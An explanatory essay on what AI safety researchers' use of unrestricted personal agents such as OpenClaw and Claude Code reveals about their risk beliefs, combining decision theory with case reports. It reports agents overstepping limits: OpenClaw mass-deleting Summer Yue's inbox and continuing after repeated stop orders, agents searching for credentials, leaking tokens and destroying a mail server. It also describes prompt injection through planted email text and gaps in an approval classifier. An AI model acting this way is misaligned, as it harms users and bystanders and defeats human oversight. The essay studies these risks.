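# What AI safety researchers' own use of risky agents shows about how experts judge risk

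## Risky AI agents and the researchers who use them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. Some people who study how agents fail also give agents free access to their own accounts and computers. One of them is Summer Yue of Meta, whose agent deleted mail from her inbox in February 2026. Giving agents this much access seems inconsistent with the warnings that people in the field publish, and it may indicate how dangerous these researchers really think agents are.

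### From instruction to action

ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot can draft a reply to a colleague, while an agent can receive the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it.

A user might connect an agent to a mailbox and type, "Archive the newsletters I never open, and check with me before deleting anything." The software around the language model sends it this instruction and a list of tools, such as search, read, archive, delete and send. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests, for example, every message with an unsubscribe link. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model might then make another call to open ten of the messages, and another to archive eight of them. This loop continues until the model produces a closing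 report instead of a call.

The agent in this example has more access than the chore requires. To archive mail, it needs a credential for the account, and a credential that allows archiving often allows deleting and sending as well. The only safeguard is an instruction, "Check with me before deleting anything," stored in the agent's working record with hundreds of newsletters. When the record exceeds its maximum length, the software shortens it, a step that engineers call context compaction, and the shortened version may leave out the instruction.

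### Prompts, auto-approve and sandboxes

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. When the model issues a delete call, for example, the software holds it, shows the user what would be deleted, and waits for approval. This is sturdier than the typed instruction because the software enforces it whatever text the model produces, but it still depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a careful reader would accept most of it too. But a habit of approving harmless requests prepares users poorly to catch the rare harmful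 one.

Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without asking for permission each time. Claude Code's broadest version, an option with the word "dangerously" in its name, turns off every permission prompt. With auto-approve on, an agent managing an inbox can delete emails without asking the user first.

Anthropic has also built a middle option, auto mode, which became Claude Code's default in August 2026. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot influence it with a persuasive rationalisation. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what an employee wanted, but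 that is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated a loosely related remark as consent. A bulk deletion following the request "Tidy my inbox" would pose this difficulty. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, noted in August 2026 that, according to a later figure, auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases, but thought it better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

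A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. An agent in a sandbox could sort an exported copy of the mailbox without harming the original, but someone would then have to apply the changes to the live account. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Most tasks that people want a personal agent to do require the network or the host machine.

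### Four routes to harm

Security engineers and safety researchers both work from threat models, which state what could go wrong, how it could happen, how likely it is and whom it would harm. Anthropic's list of threat models gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The list does not cover who would be harmed or whether anyone could repair the damage, and those points matter most for judging what a researcher does with a private mailbox.

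In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared mailbox for a private one and delete messages that a colleague still needs. Anthropic describes a similar case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Such mistakes mostly harm the user, with some harm to people who share the resource. Much of the harm is reversible, since archived mail can be restored and deleted mail usually stays in a trash folder for a while, but mail purged without a backup can't be recovered.

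An overeager action is one that the agent takes to help with the task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent told to thin out a mailbox might also email forty senders and ask them to stop. Anthropic's examples include an agent that hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. In other incidents, agents deleted remote branches of code, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and tried to change a live database. These actions can harm the user and, at work, everybody who depends on the same systems. Some of the damage can be repaired, since the owner can revoke a leaked token and colleagues may have another copy of the deleted code, but the user can't take back emails the agent has sent.

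In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. An inbox is an easy target because anyone who knows the address can put text there. A message disguised as a newsletter could carry an instruction to forward every password-reset email to a stranger. The user suffers first, but the inbox also holds messages from other people, who never agreed to give an agent access to them. Once private information has leaked, no one can take it back. Willison worries about this route more than about accidental damage, with good reason, because an attacker can choose the harm rather than leaving it to chance.

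Finally, a model may pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. With access to an inbox, it might quietly set up a forwarding rule or copy a credential for a purpose the user never set. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. The company tuned its classifier to mistakes and overeager actions because those were the failures it had specific examples of. The harm that safety researchers fear from misalignment could affect everyone and may be permanent. A researcher who refuses to connect an inbox avoids the mistakes, the overreach and the planted instructions, but barely reduces the danger from misaligned models.

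### OpenClaw and the spread of personal agents

The agent in Yue's case was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Its earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot, and it suddenly became popular at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a virtual machine in the cloud. It connects a language model the user chooses to files, a browser, email, calendars and almost any online service that accepts commands from other programs. The user gives it instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or another messaging app.

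According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the agent keeps its memory in a few text files. One describes the user, another sets rules for the agent's behaviour, and a third specifies when and how it connects to its applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so the agent can change its own rules. Sandboxes are optional. Within days the project had drawn 2 million visitors and millions of installations. Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. Many wanted to keep private data away from attackers and "well-meaning but accident-prone agents".

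Caution about OpenClaw was warranted. In Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (2026), the security researcher Hassan Asghar recounts that Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project, without security at the forefront, and has since made security the main priority. The program stored credentials unencrypted, where any other process on the computer could read them. Users also wrote and shared add-ons called skills, and a malicious skill could run harmful commands through OpenClaw's command-line access. For *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Goldman (2026) asked two security specialists about its safety. Ben Seri of Zafran Security said that ordinary users should experiment as if they were handling a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. Colin Shea-Blymyer, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that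 the average user might want to stay away, but also understood why people would not, because more access makes such an agent more fun and interesting as well as more dangerous. Horne (2026), in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line*, recalls that reviewers at the website Android Authority found OpenClaw "impressively capable" when it could act freely, but also saw how prompt injection could cause it to use the same access against its owner.

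While some companies barred their staff from running OpenClaw, OpenAI hired its creator, Steinberger. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he would work there on "the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support.

By the autumn, personal agents were a mass-market product. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent. A quarter of them used it daily, and the most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Fewer people used Muse regularly than had set it up. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from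 about the start of October showing that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

On September 29, OpenAI answered Meta Muse with Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on December 2 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to those who pay $20, and opened them to users in Europe. *Your AI agent will run your errands*, by Mithun MK, covers several other agents, including Gemini Spark, Hermes and Grok Bot.

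Muse and Dots each run on their own machine, as did many hobbyists' copies of OpenClaw. This protects the files on the user's laptop. It does much less to protect a connected mailbox or payment card, because the agent reaches those through the user's account, whichever machine it runs on.

As these products spread, observers can also infer less from a researcher's choice to use one. Running OpenClaw in February 2026 meant installing new software while security specialists were warning against it in the press. By December, a $20 subscription included a personal agent, and a researcher who used one might be doing no more than millions of other customers.

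### Which experts, and which questions

In this puzzle, a safety researcher is someone whose main work is to find out how AI systems could come to act against people's intentions, and how to detect or prevent it. Security specialists such as Asghar and Shea-Blymyer protect computers and data, mainly against intruders. Their expertise is most relevant to prompt injection and leaked credentials, and they may have no settled opinion about models with goals of their own. Company executives have products to sell, so their public enthusiasm for agents is partly advertising.

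The public examples come from several of these groups, and some people belong to more than one. Seri is a security specialist who also co-founded a security company. Yue led alignment work at a company that now sells a personal agent. If a security specialist isolates OpenClaw on a spare computer, that is evidence of how much they fear theft and accidents, but very weak evidence of how much they fear misalignment.

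The setting also matters, because it affects how much choice a researcher has. Personal use means that a researcher chooses to run an agent on their own accounts, files or machines. Dogfooding, a software industry term, means that the people who make a product use it in their own work, before or alongside its release. The 10,000 employee actions on which Anthropic tested auto mode are an example. Internal deployment is broader and includes any use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before the public has it. An engineer whose whole team works with the company's agent has much less choice than one who connects a private mailbox to an agent in their own time.

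Observers hope to learn about researchers' risk perception from their use of risky agents. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, as shown in words, ratings or behaviour. The three can differ without anyone being dishonest. For example, a researcher may speak about danger to everyone, give a survey a probability for the next thirty years, and set up an agent while thinking only about next week's email.

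A charge of hypocrisy therefore combines three questions. The first is whether researchers' actions contradict their warnings, which depends on the harm they warned about. A warning about misaligned models has little bearing on whether to let an agent archive newsletters. If the actions do contradict the warnings, the second question is why. The researcher may privately think the risk is small, may think it is worth taking, may have grown used to it or may never have considered it. The third question is how much weight other people should give to expert warnings and what rules companies should set for their agents. Answering the first two doesn't answer the third, because a researcher who is careless with a mailbox can still be right about the danger.

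## Theory: what a choice can show about a belief

### Measuring belief by action

Philosophers and economists have long tried to infer people's beliefs from what they do. Frank Ramsey set out the classic method in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He imagined that he was walking along a road he thought was probably the right one, and saw someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. Whether he goes over to ask depends on how much trouble it would be, how bad it would be to arrive at the wrong place, and how sure he is of the road. Suppose the right destination is worth $100 more to him than the wrong one, and he would accept at most $10 worth of trouble to ask. Then he must be 90% sure of the road. In general, his degree of belief is 1 − f/(r − w), where r and w are the values of the right and wrong destinations and f is the most trouble he would accept.

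Someone who runs an agent faces a similar choice at each permission prompt. Reading the prompt takes a little effort but might catch a mistake, so a user who turns prompts off appears confident in the agent.

Ramsey knew that this method requires measuring the person's values first. Money is a rough measure of them, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person and because some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. He therefore started with an event that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. If the person is equally happy to win the better of two prizes on heads or on tails, they must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use gambles on the coin to compare how much the person values other outcomes, and use those values to measure the person's other beliefs. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the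 psychological reading of these numbers and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Nobody has applied Ramsey's procedure to a safety researcher before observing their choice to install an agent. Observers usually see only that choice and have to guess at the values behind it.

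### When an agent is worth the risk

Let B be the benefit of using an agent for a week, p the chance that using it causes serious damage that week, and L the size of the loss. Under expected utility theory, a person should use the agent if B is greater than p times L. Someone who follows this rule and uses the agent must think that p is less than B/L. This is only an upper limit on their estimate, so they might think the risk is just below B/L or close to zero.

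For example, suppose an agent saves a researcher $200 worth of time a week, and the worst it could do to them is destroy files that would cost $5,000 to replace. Using it makes sense if the weekly chance of that loss is below 200/5,000, or 4%. At 4% a week, the researcher would have an 88% chance of losing the files at least once in a year, and would lose them about twice a year on average. They would still break even, with $10,400 of time saved against $10,400 of expected losses. So a researcher can sensibly use an agent while expecting it to destroy their files, and can say so in public without contradicting themselves.

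Now suppose the same failure could also cost other people $1,000,000, perhaps because the researcher's mailbox contains confidential documents from many colleagues. If the researcher counts this loss in full, L is $1,005,000 and the limit falls to about 0.02%, or one week in 5,000. But the researcher might care less about other people's money than about their own. The limit therefore depends on how much weight they give to it:

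| Value the user puts on $1 of other people's loss | Loss that counts (L) | Use makes sense if the weekly risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $5,000 | 4% |
| 1 cent | $15,000 | 1.3% |
| 10 cents | $105,000 | 0.19% |
| $1 | $1,005,000 | 0.02% |

Someone who sees the researcher use this agent can conclude that the researcher either thinks the risk is very low or gives little weight to other people's losses, but can't tell which from the choice alone. If the researcher also says the weekly risk is about 0.1%, the observer can infer that the researcher values a dollar of other people's loss at less than about 20 cents, because otherwise using the agent wouldn't make sense.

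B is the benefit over the next best option, which is often a more restricted agent rather than doing the work by hand. If a sandboxed agent would save $150 of the $200 with almost no risk, the extra freedom is worth only $50 a week, and the limit on personal loss falls from 4% to 1%. Running an agent unrestricted is therefore better evidence of confidence than simply running one.

Likewise, p is the risk that the use adds. If a researcher thinks that letting today's agent sort their mail doesn't change the chance of a future catastrophe, then p for that catastrophe is close to zero, however large L is, and their use of the agent doesn't show how much they fear the catastrophe.

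### Separating belief from value

The researcher's choice depends only on the product of p, the probability of a loss, and L, its size. A 1% chance of losing $5,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 both have an expected loss of $50, and someone guided by expected utility would treat them alike. Observing more choices doesn't necessarily make it possible to separate p from L, as work on the foundations of statistics has shown.

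Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they fit exactly one assignment of probabilities to events. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines the theorem's assumption that a given prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's conditions don't imply this assumption, and that without it infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences. Raising the probability of an event and reducing the value of every outcome in it by the same factor leaves every choice unchanged.

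Baccelli works through a well-known example about a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets. Suppose Smith thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If she lives, he will value money at its face value. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and a sum of money will be worth only its square root to him. The decision theorist offers him a choice between two bets. The first pays $100 if his wife dies. The second pays $100 if an event occurs that is possible only if she lives and that he gives a 10% chance. The first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he picks the second, as if he thought her death was less likely than the 10% event. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks the first. The two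 choices suggest opposite conclusions about his beliefs, even though his beliefs haven't changed.

Baccelli also imagines an expert on a country's politics who is sure that a certain candidate will win and thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she won from it. She will never bet on him, so anyone who predicts the election from her bets will get it wrong.

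People who think that AI might kill everyone are in a similar position. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen challenged them to buy put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. He wrote that they could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these but hardly any of them do, perhaps because deep down they don't think it will be that bad. Cowen was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thought betting on a fall would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, well before everyone dies, when holders of put options could cash in.

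This is a fair challenge to people who expect such a stage, but many don't. The newsletter Slow Boring responded that the investment advice its author gets from safety people is mostly optimistic about the market. For example, they recommend buying Nvidia shares or call options that pay out if prices rise quickly, because their thesis starts from AI improving rapidly. The same fear could lead one person to bet on a rise and another on a fall, so the missing put options mean little unless we know what the person expects to happen.

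A similar problem arises with personal agents, and it can even reverse the usual inference, because a researcher who is more worried about AI may have more reason to use one. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is only a few years away may value each hour of work this year much more than someone who thinks there is plenty of time. If the hours an agent saves are worth $1,000 a week instead of $200, the highest personal risk worth accepting rises from 4% to 20%.

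Some economists would avoid the question of beliefs altogether. According to revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson started in 1938, preferences are simply patterns in what people choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) defends the standard objection that one can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. For example, if Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, anyone who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she does next. Similarly, someone who connects an agent to a mailbox without realising that it can delete messages hasn't accepted the risk of deletion.

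The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. In a later book chapter, *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he added that economists in practice treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, even though some of them claim otherwise. Beck notes that several philosophers have recently defended revealed preference theory. Even if they are right, the theory wouldn't help here, because we can't learn how dangerous a researcher thinks agents are from a theory that only describes patterns of choice.

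In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected to the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument depends on separating narrow self-interest from sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's welfare affects their own, and from commitment when they do what they think is right even at a cost to themselves. A researcher might refuse to use an agent out of commitment, because they don't want to pay an AI company, while thinking that their files would be perfectly safe. Refusal is therefore no more reliable than use as a measure of how risky a researcher thinks an agent is.

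Sen also complained that economists use a single ranking of options to represent too many things. In a passage quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that the ranking is supposed to represent a person's interests and welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices, and that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". When safety researchers warn people about agents, they are usually expressing a view of what should be done. When they install an agent on their own laptops, they are making an actual choice. An honest person's choices can differ from their view of what should be done.

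Researchers can isolate belief, at least in a laboratory. In *An Experiment on Stated Beliefs, Revealed Beliefs, and Social-Image Motivation* (Andreoni and Sanchez, 2014), participants played a game in which trusting an opponent made sense only if enough opponents were trustworthy. The experimenters asked participants what they believed about their opponents. They also offered to swap the outcome of the game for a plain gamble with the same possible prizes. Because the prizes were the same, whether someone took the swap depended on which odds they thought were better.

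One could ask agent users a similar question: "Would you rather let your agent run for another week, or get the same time savings with a 1% chance, drawn by lottery, of the same damage to the same people?" B and L are the same in both options, so they cancel out, along with whatever weight the user gives to other people. Anyone who prefers the agent thinks that p is below 1%. But nobody could actually run this lottery, so we would learn only what people say they would choose. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution to the problem of varying values needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. An observer who distrusts what people say would therefore still have to ask them.

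### Three defences of unrestricted use

In January 2026 a member of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, complained that some of them were letting coding agents run completely unrestricted. The post was titled *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, after Claude Code's broadest auto-approve option. The author didn't think running Claude Code was catastrophic, but thought letting agents run unrestricted was a bad standard, and considered three reasons people might give for doing it.

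The author accepted "It's not dangerous yet" as a reasonable claim, since many people were using coding agents and there had been no catastrophic accidents. But the author worried that if models get slightly better every two months and users keep allowing the same things out of habit, they could drift into much riskier behaviour without noticing. The author advised deciding in advance which risks are acceptable. Someone who doesn't mind a small chance of losing all their files should say so, then check a year later whether that is still the worst that could happen.

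The defence is sound for catastrophe but weaker for smaller losses, because it takes a lot of experience to show that a risk is small. If an agent has run for n weeks without serious damage, its user can rule out, with 95% confidence, only weekly risks above roughly 3/n. It would take about 75 weeks without serious damage to show that the risk is below the 4% limit in the example, and about 15,000 weeks, or nearly 300 years, to show that it is below 0.02%. Users could gather this much evidence sooner by pooling their experience, if they reliably reported what went wrong. But one researcher's trouble-free year is almost no evidence about rare harms to other people.

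The smaller accidents also came soon after the post. In late February, Summer Yue's agent began mass-deleting her messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). Bau Lab (2026) studied agents with real access to email and other tools and described ten cases of security failures, including an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret. The study also found cases in which agents kept to appropriate limits. This is roughly what one would expect from a tool that is useful on most days and occasionally does serious local damage.

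**"The benefits outweigh the risks"** is the rule about B and pL in ordinary language. The author agreed that agents are very useful and will become more so, but pointed out that people who fear superintelligence aren't worried that it would hurt their productivity. The abilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. The author doubted that users could weigh the two properly, because the benefits are easy to count and the risks are invisible. The author thought it would be better to put hard limits on the damage an agent could do (its "blast radius") and then get as much work out of it as possible within those limits.

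The arithmetic supports this advice. A user who can't estimate p may still be able to control L. Suppose the researcher in the example gives the agent a separate machine with copies of a few files and no access to anybody's mail, so that the most damage it can do is $500 in repairs. The limit on p then rises from 0.02% to 40%, so the researcher no longer needs to know whether the true risk is 0.01% or 1%.

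Several commenters already worked this way. One ran Claude Code with all the prompts off, but inside a container, a kind of sandbox. Another thought even a virtual machine wasn't safe enough if it ran on a computer the user depended on, because coding agents were becoming nearly as good as human security experts at finding ways out. That commenter would use a system they didn't care about and control what personal information went into it.

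Another commenter, tired of Claude Code asking for permission a hundred times an hour, suggested having another agent handle the requests, much as auto mode now does. If most people approve permission prompts without looking closely, turning them off adds little risk and saves a lot of tedium. A researcher who turns them off may think the prompts do little good, without having much confidence in agents.

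**"Only a far more capable system matters."** The author connected this defence with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. On this view, today's models can't operate entirely on their own or improve themselves, so they can't cause a catastrophe even with unrestricted internet access. Somebody will eventually build a system that can, and restrictions won't help then, because it will find a way round any barrier as long as it can communicate with anyone. The permission settings on a researcher's laptop therefore make no difference in either case.

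The author admitted that this was "somewhat of a strawman". MIRI hadn't said current models were safe, and as far as the author knew, it didn't favour running today's coding agents unsupervised. But the author thought the attitude was common in the field. MIRI directs its main warning at much more capable systems. *The Problem*, its introduction to AI as an extinction threat, starts from the AI companies' goal of building AI that can do anything a human can.

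The author answered that real trouble starts well before agents reach human level, because a far weaker unrestricted agent might still run malicious code, steal sensitive information or acquire funds. Smaller risks still matter when larger ones exist, just as people should keep asbestos out of their roofs even if a nuclear power is threatening their country. Weak computer security could also make a larger disaster worse, for example by disrupting the international coordination that a pandemic would require.

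One commenter hadn't seen anyone argue that giving Claude Code generous permissions would doom humanity. The commenter expected a more ordinary disaster, in which the agent wrecks the system it runs on and the information there ends up on the internet. Another argued that careful handling of agents makes sense as a worldwide norm if AI improves gradually, or if the danger comes from many agents on many computers. This commenter added that people in the field could push for better security products and would get some practice in thinking about security, but conceded that the effect might be too small to matter.

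The third defence explains why someone can fear extinction and still use an agent. According to this defence, the use adds nothing to the risk of extinction, so p is zero for that harm. A person could accept this even if they rejected the simple two-stage story. But the defence covers no other harm. It doesn't excuse a researcher who exposes colleagues' messages to an agent, even if a superintelligence would have read them anyway.

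The author concluded that people who let Claude run and test code on their computers would "probably be fine (as of January 2026)", but should have an explicit model of the risks they allow. The author admitted not being well informed about agent security and so made no specific technical recommendations. Such explicit models would make researchers' beliefs much easier to infer. A researcher who had written "I accept a small chance of losing my files, and no chance of leaking anyone else's" would have separated p from L in advance.

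### Weakness of will

All these inferences assume that people do what they think best, but people often act against their own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will.

A programmer gives an example in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, writing "I know I shouldn't" about running Claude Code with every permission prompt turned off. The programmer found it unbearable to approve trivial requests every 30 seconds and made unrestricted mode the default, but now worries that Claude will one day erase the whole computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, resolved to avoid a similar practice but gave in after about two hours.

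If we adjust B after the fact to fit every choice, no choice could break the rule, and we could not use the rule to infer anything about p. An economist might do this by saying that the programmer values relief from boredom more than the files, and then counting that relief in B. It is better to look for other signs, such as how a user would react if somebody set up a sandbox for them. A weak-willed user would probably be glad, whereas a user who thinks the risk is negligible would find it a nuisance.

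The software engineer Steve Yegge, whom Willison (2025) quotes, behaved much like the programmer but seems to have had a different attitude. Yegge enjoys giving coding agents more and more permissions to see how productive they can be. He gave one access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. He calls running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" and says people should do it only if they are willing to take dangerous and stupid risks with their code and systems, as he evidently is. He hadn't yet given his agents access to his bank account, which suggests that his limits depend on how much he could lose.

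The programmer thinks the risk isn't worth taking but takes it anyway, while Yegge thinks the risk is high and accepts it. Neither believes that unrestricted agents are safe, though someone who saw only their behaviour would conclude that both do.

Inconsistency of this kind is common among people who worry about AI. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI*, an essay of advice for them, that their reactions rarely fit their beliefs and that many of them effectively suppress what they have learned. If so, a researcher who keeps ordinary habits may hold a belief they haven't acted on yet.

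### Hypocrisy as evidence

A weak-willed person believes the warning but fails to live by it, while a hypocrite, in the strict sense, only pretends to believe it. The two look the same from outside, and neither makes the warning false. A smoker, for example, is right to say that smoking causes cancer. Whether agents leak private mail depends on how they behave when they meet planted instructions, which researchers can test whatever the person who gave the warning does at home.

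The speaker's behaviour matters when listeners have to take the warning on trust. Most people can't check a researcher's claim about misaligned models themselves, so they rely partly on the researcher's sincerity and judgement. Behaviour matters even more if the researcher knows things that the public doesn't, for example from working inside an AI company, because their choices might then reflect private information that their public statements leave out.

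How much a choice shows about a person's sincerity depends on how often sincere and insincere people would make it. As an invented example, suppose a listener is 70% sure that a researcher sincerely believes a warning about unrestricted agents. The listener thinks that 40% of sincere people would run such an agent anyway, because of safeguards, deadlines or weakness of will, and that 80% of insincere people would. Seeing the researcher run one should lower the listener's confidence to about 54%. If agents became so common that 80% of sincere people and 90% of insincere people used them, the same observation should lower it only to about 67%. A choice that nearly everyone makes is therefore weak evidence that any one person is insincere.

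What people say can mislead too, and sometimes their behaviour is a better guide to what they believe. In the trust experiment, Andreoni and Sanchez asked whether people act on their beliefs, as economists usually assume, or adjust their stated beliefs to justify what they have done. The gap between stated and revealed beliefs was largest among participants who both thought strategically and chose selfishly. The experiment used a simple game with money, so the result may not carry over to experts who speak in public. But it suggests a reason to be suspicious of a stated belief when it excuses an action the speaker has gained from. That suspicion applies more to a researcher who starts saying that agents are safe shortly after coming to depend on one than to a researcher who keeps warning about them and looks foolish.

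### A test for a real mismatch

A researcher's use of an agent conflicts with their warning only if four conditions hold.

Researchers' use of an agent contradicts their warning only if the warning covers that agent. Many warnings, including MIRI's main one, are about systems that don't exist yet, so using a current product is compatible with them. But a researcher who has written that people shouldn't give today's agents access to their email would contradict that warning by giving one access to their own. Dates also matter, because someone may have warned about one year's models and started using the next year's after seeing improvements.

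The warning also has to cover the harm that the use could cause. A warning about misaligned models doesn't cover the harm that an agent could cause by archiving newsletters. It matters, too, who would bear the loss. A researcher can accept a risk to their own files and still consistently tell companies not to expose customers' files to the same risk.

Third, no safeguard should explain the choice. Willison once gave a talk in which he told the audience never to use Claude Code's unrestricted option, then presented three projects he had completed with it. Whether he contradicted himself depends on where the agent ran and what it could reach. On a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, the risk he was warning about would mostly be absent. Safeguards make beliefs harder to infer because the user is changing the odds of the event they are betting on, which decision theorists call moral hazard.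 Baccelli (2019) argues that moral hazard is not, in general, enough to solve the problem of values that vary with what happens, so the effort people put into safeguards may not show how likely they think an accident is. Someone who builds an elaborate sandbox may think an accident is likely, or may just have files they would hate to lose.

Lastly, the researcher must be using the agent by choice, which is often not the case at work, and the use must not itself be research. Researchers who give an agent real access to see how it fails, as those at Bau Lab did, are acting on the warning. They benefit from what they learn from an accident, so even a high chance of one needn't deter them. But letting an agent sort a researcher's private mail for months, with nobody recording what it does, is hardly an experiment.

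A hypothetical researcher passes all four parts of the test. They have warned that today's agents have a 1% chance each week of leaking other people's confidential mail, but they choose to give one unrestricted access to a mailbox full of it to save time. With the figures from the earlier example, they save $200 a week at an expected cost to other people of $10,000. Either they don't believe their own 1% estimate, they value a dollar of other people's loss at less than about 1.5 cents, or they are doing something they think is wrong.

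## Case reports: experts who gave agents wide access to their own machines

No public case is as clear as that of the hypothetical researcher. The real people who have described giving agents wide access had issued vaguer warnings, taken some precautions, or risked little besides their own property. The four well-known cases involve Summer Yue and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety; Sam Altman, who runs an AI company; and Simon Willison, who develops software and writes about its security. Only the cases of Yue and Shlegeris can therefore show how safety researchers behave.

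### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Before OpenClaw existed, she co-wrote a conference paper called *Aligned LLMs are not aligned browser agents*. An earlier version was titled *Refusal-trained LLMs are easily jailbroken as browser agents*. Both titles mean that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in a chat may still carry them out when it controls a web browser. The paper didn't directly warn about Yue's accident, because her request to OpenClaw was harmless. But what went wrong was close to the paper's general lesson, that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

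Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, gave it access to several email accounts and sent it instructions through WhatsApp. OpenClaw was already archiving old mail from some accounts when she added another inbox, which held personal email, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*.

Yue had taken precautions. She first tried the routine on what she called a "toy inbox", where it worked for weeks. When she moved to her real inbox, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's text files. Judging by these precautions, she thought the agent might act without permission and believed she had prevented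 that.

The real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and Yue concluded that her instruction got lost in the process. A screenshot that Willison reproduced on his blog on 23 February 2026 shows the agent running commands to trash everything from before February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop doing anything, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, with code comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac Mini and killed every process on it.

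Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. The software may have held those messages until the agent finished its current run. If so, Yue could not have stopped the agent from her phone, even if the model would have followed her instructions.

Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling an audience in Barcelona that OpenClaw deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Dataconomy reports that more than 200 emails were deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the figure as "hundreds". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

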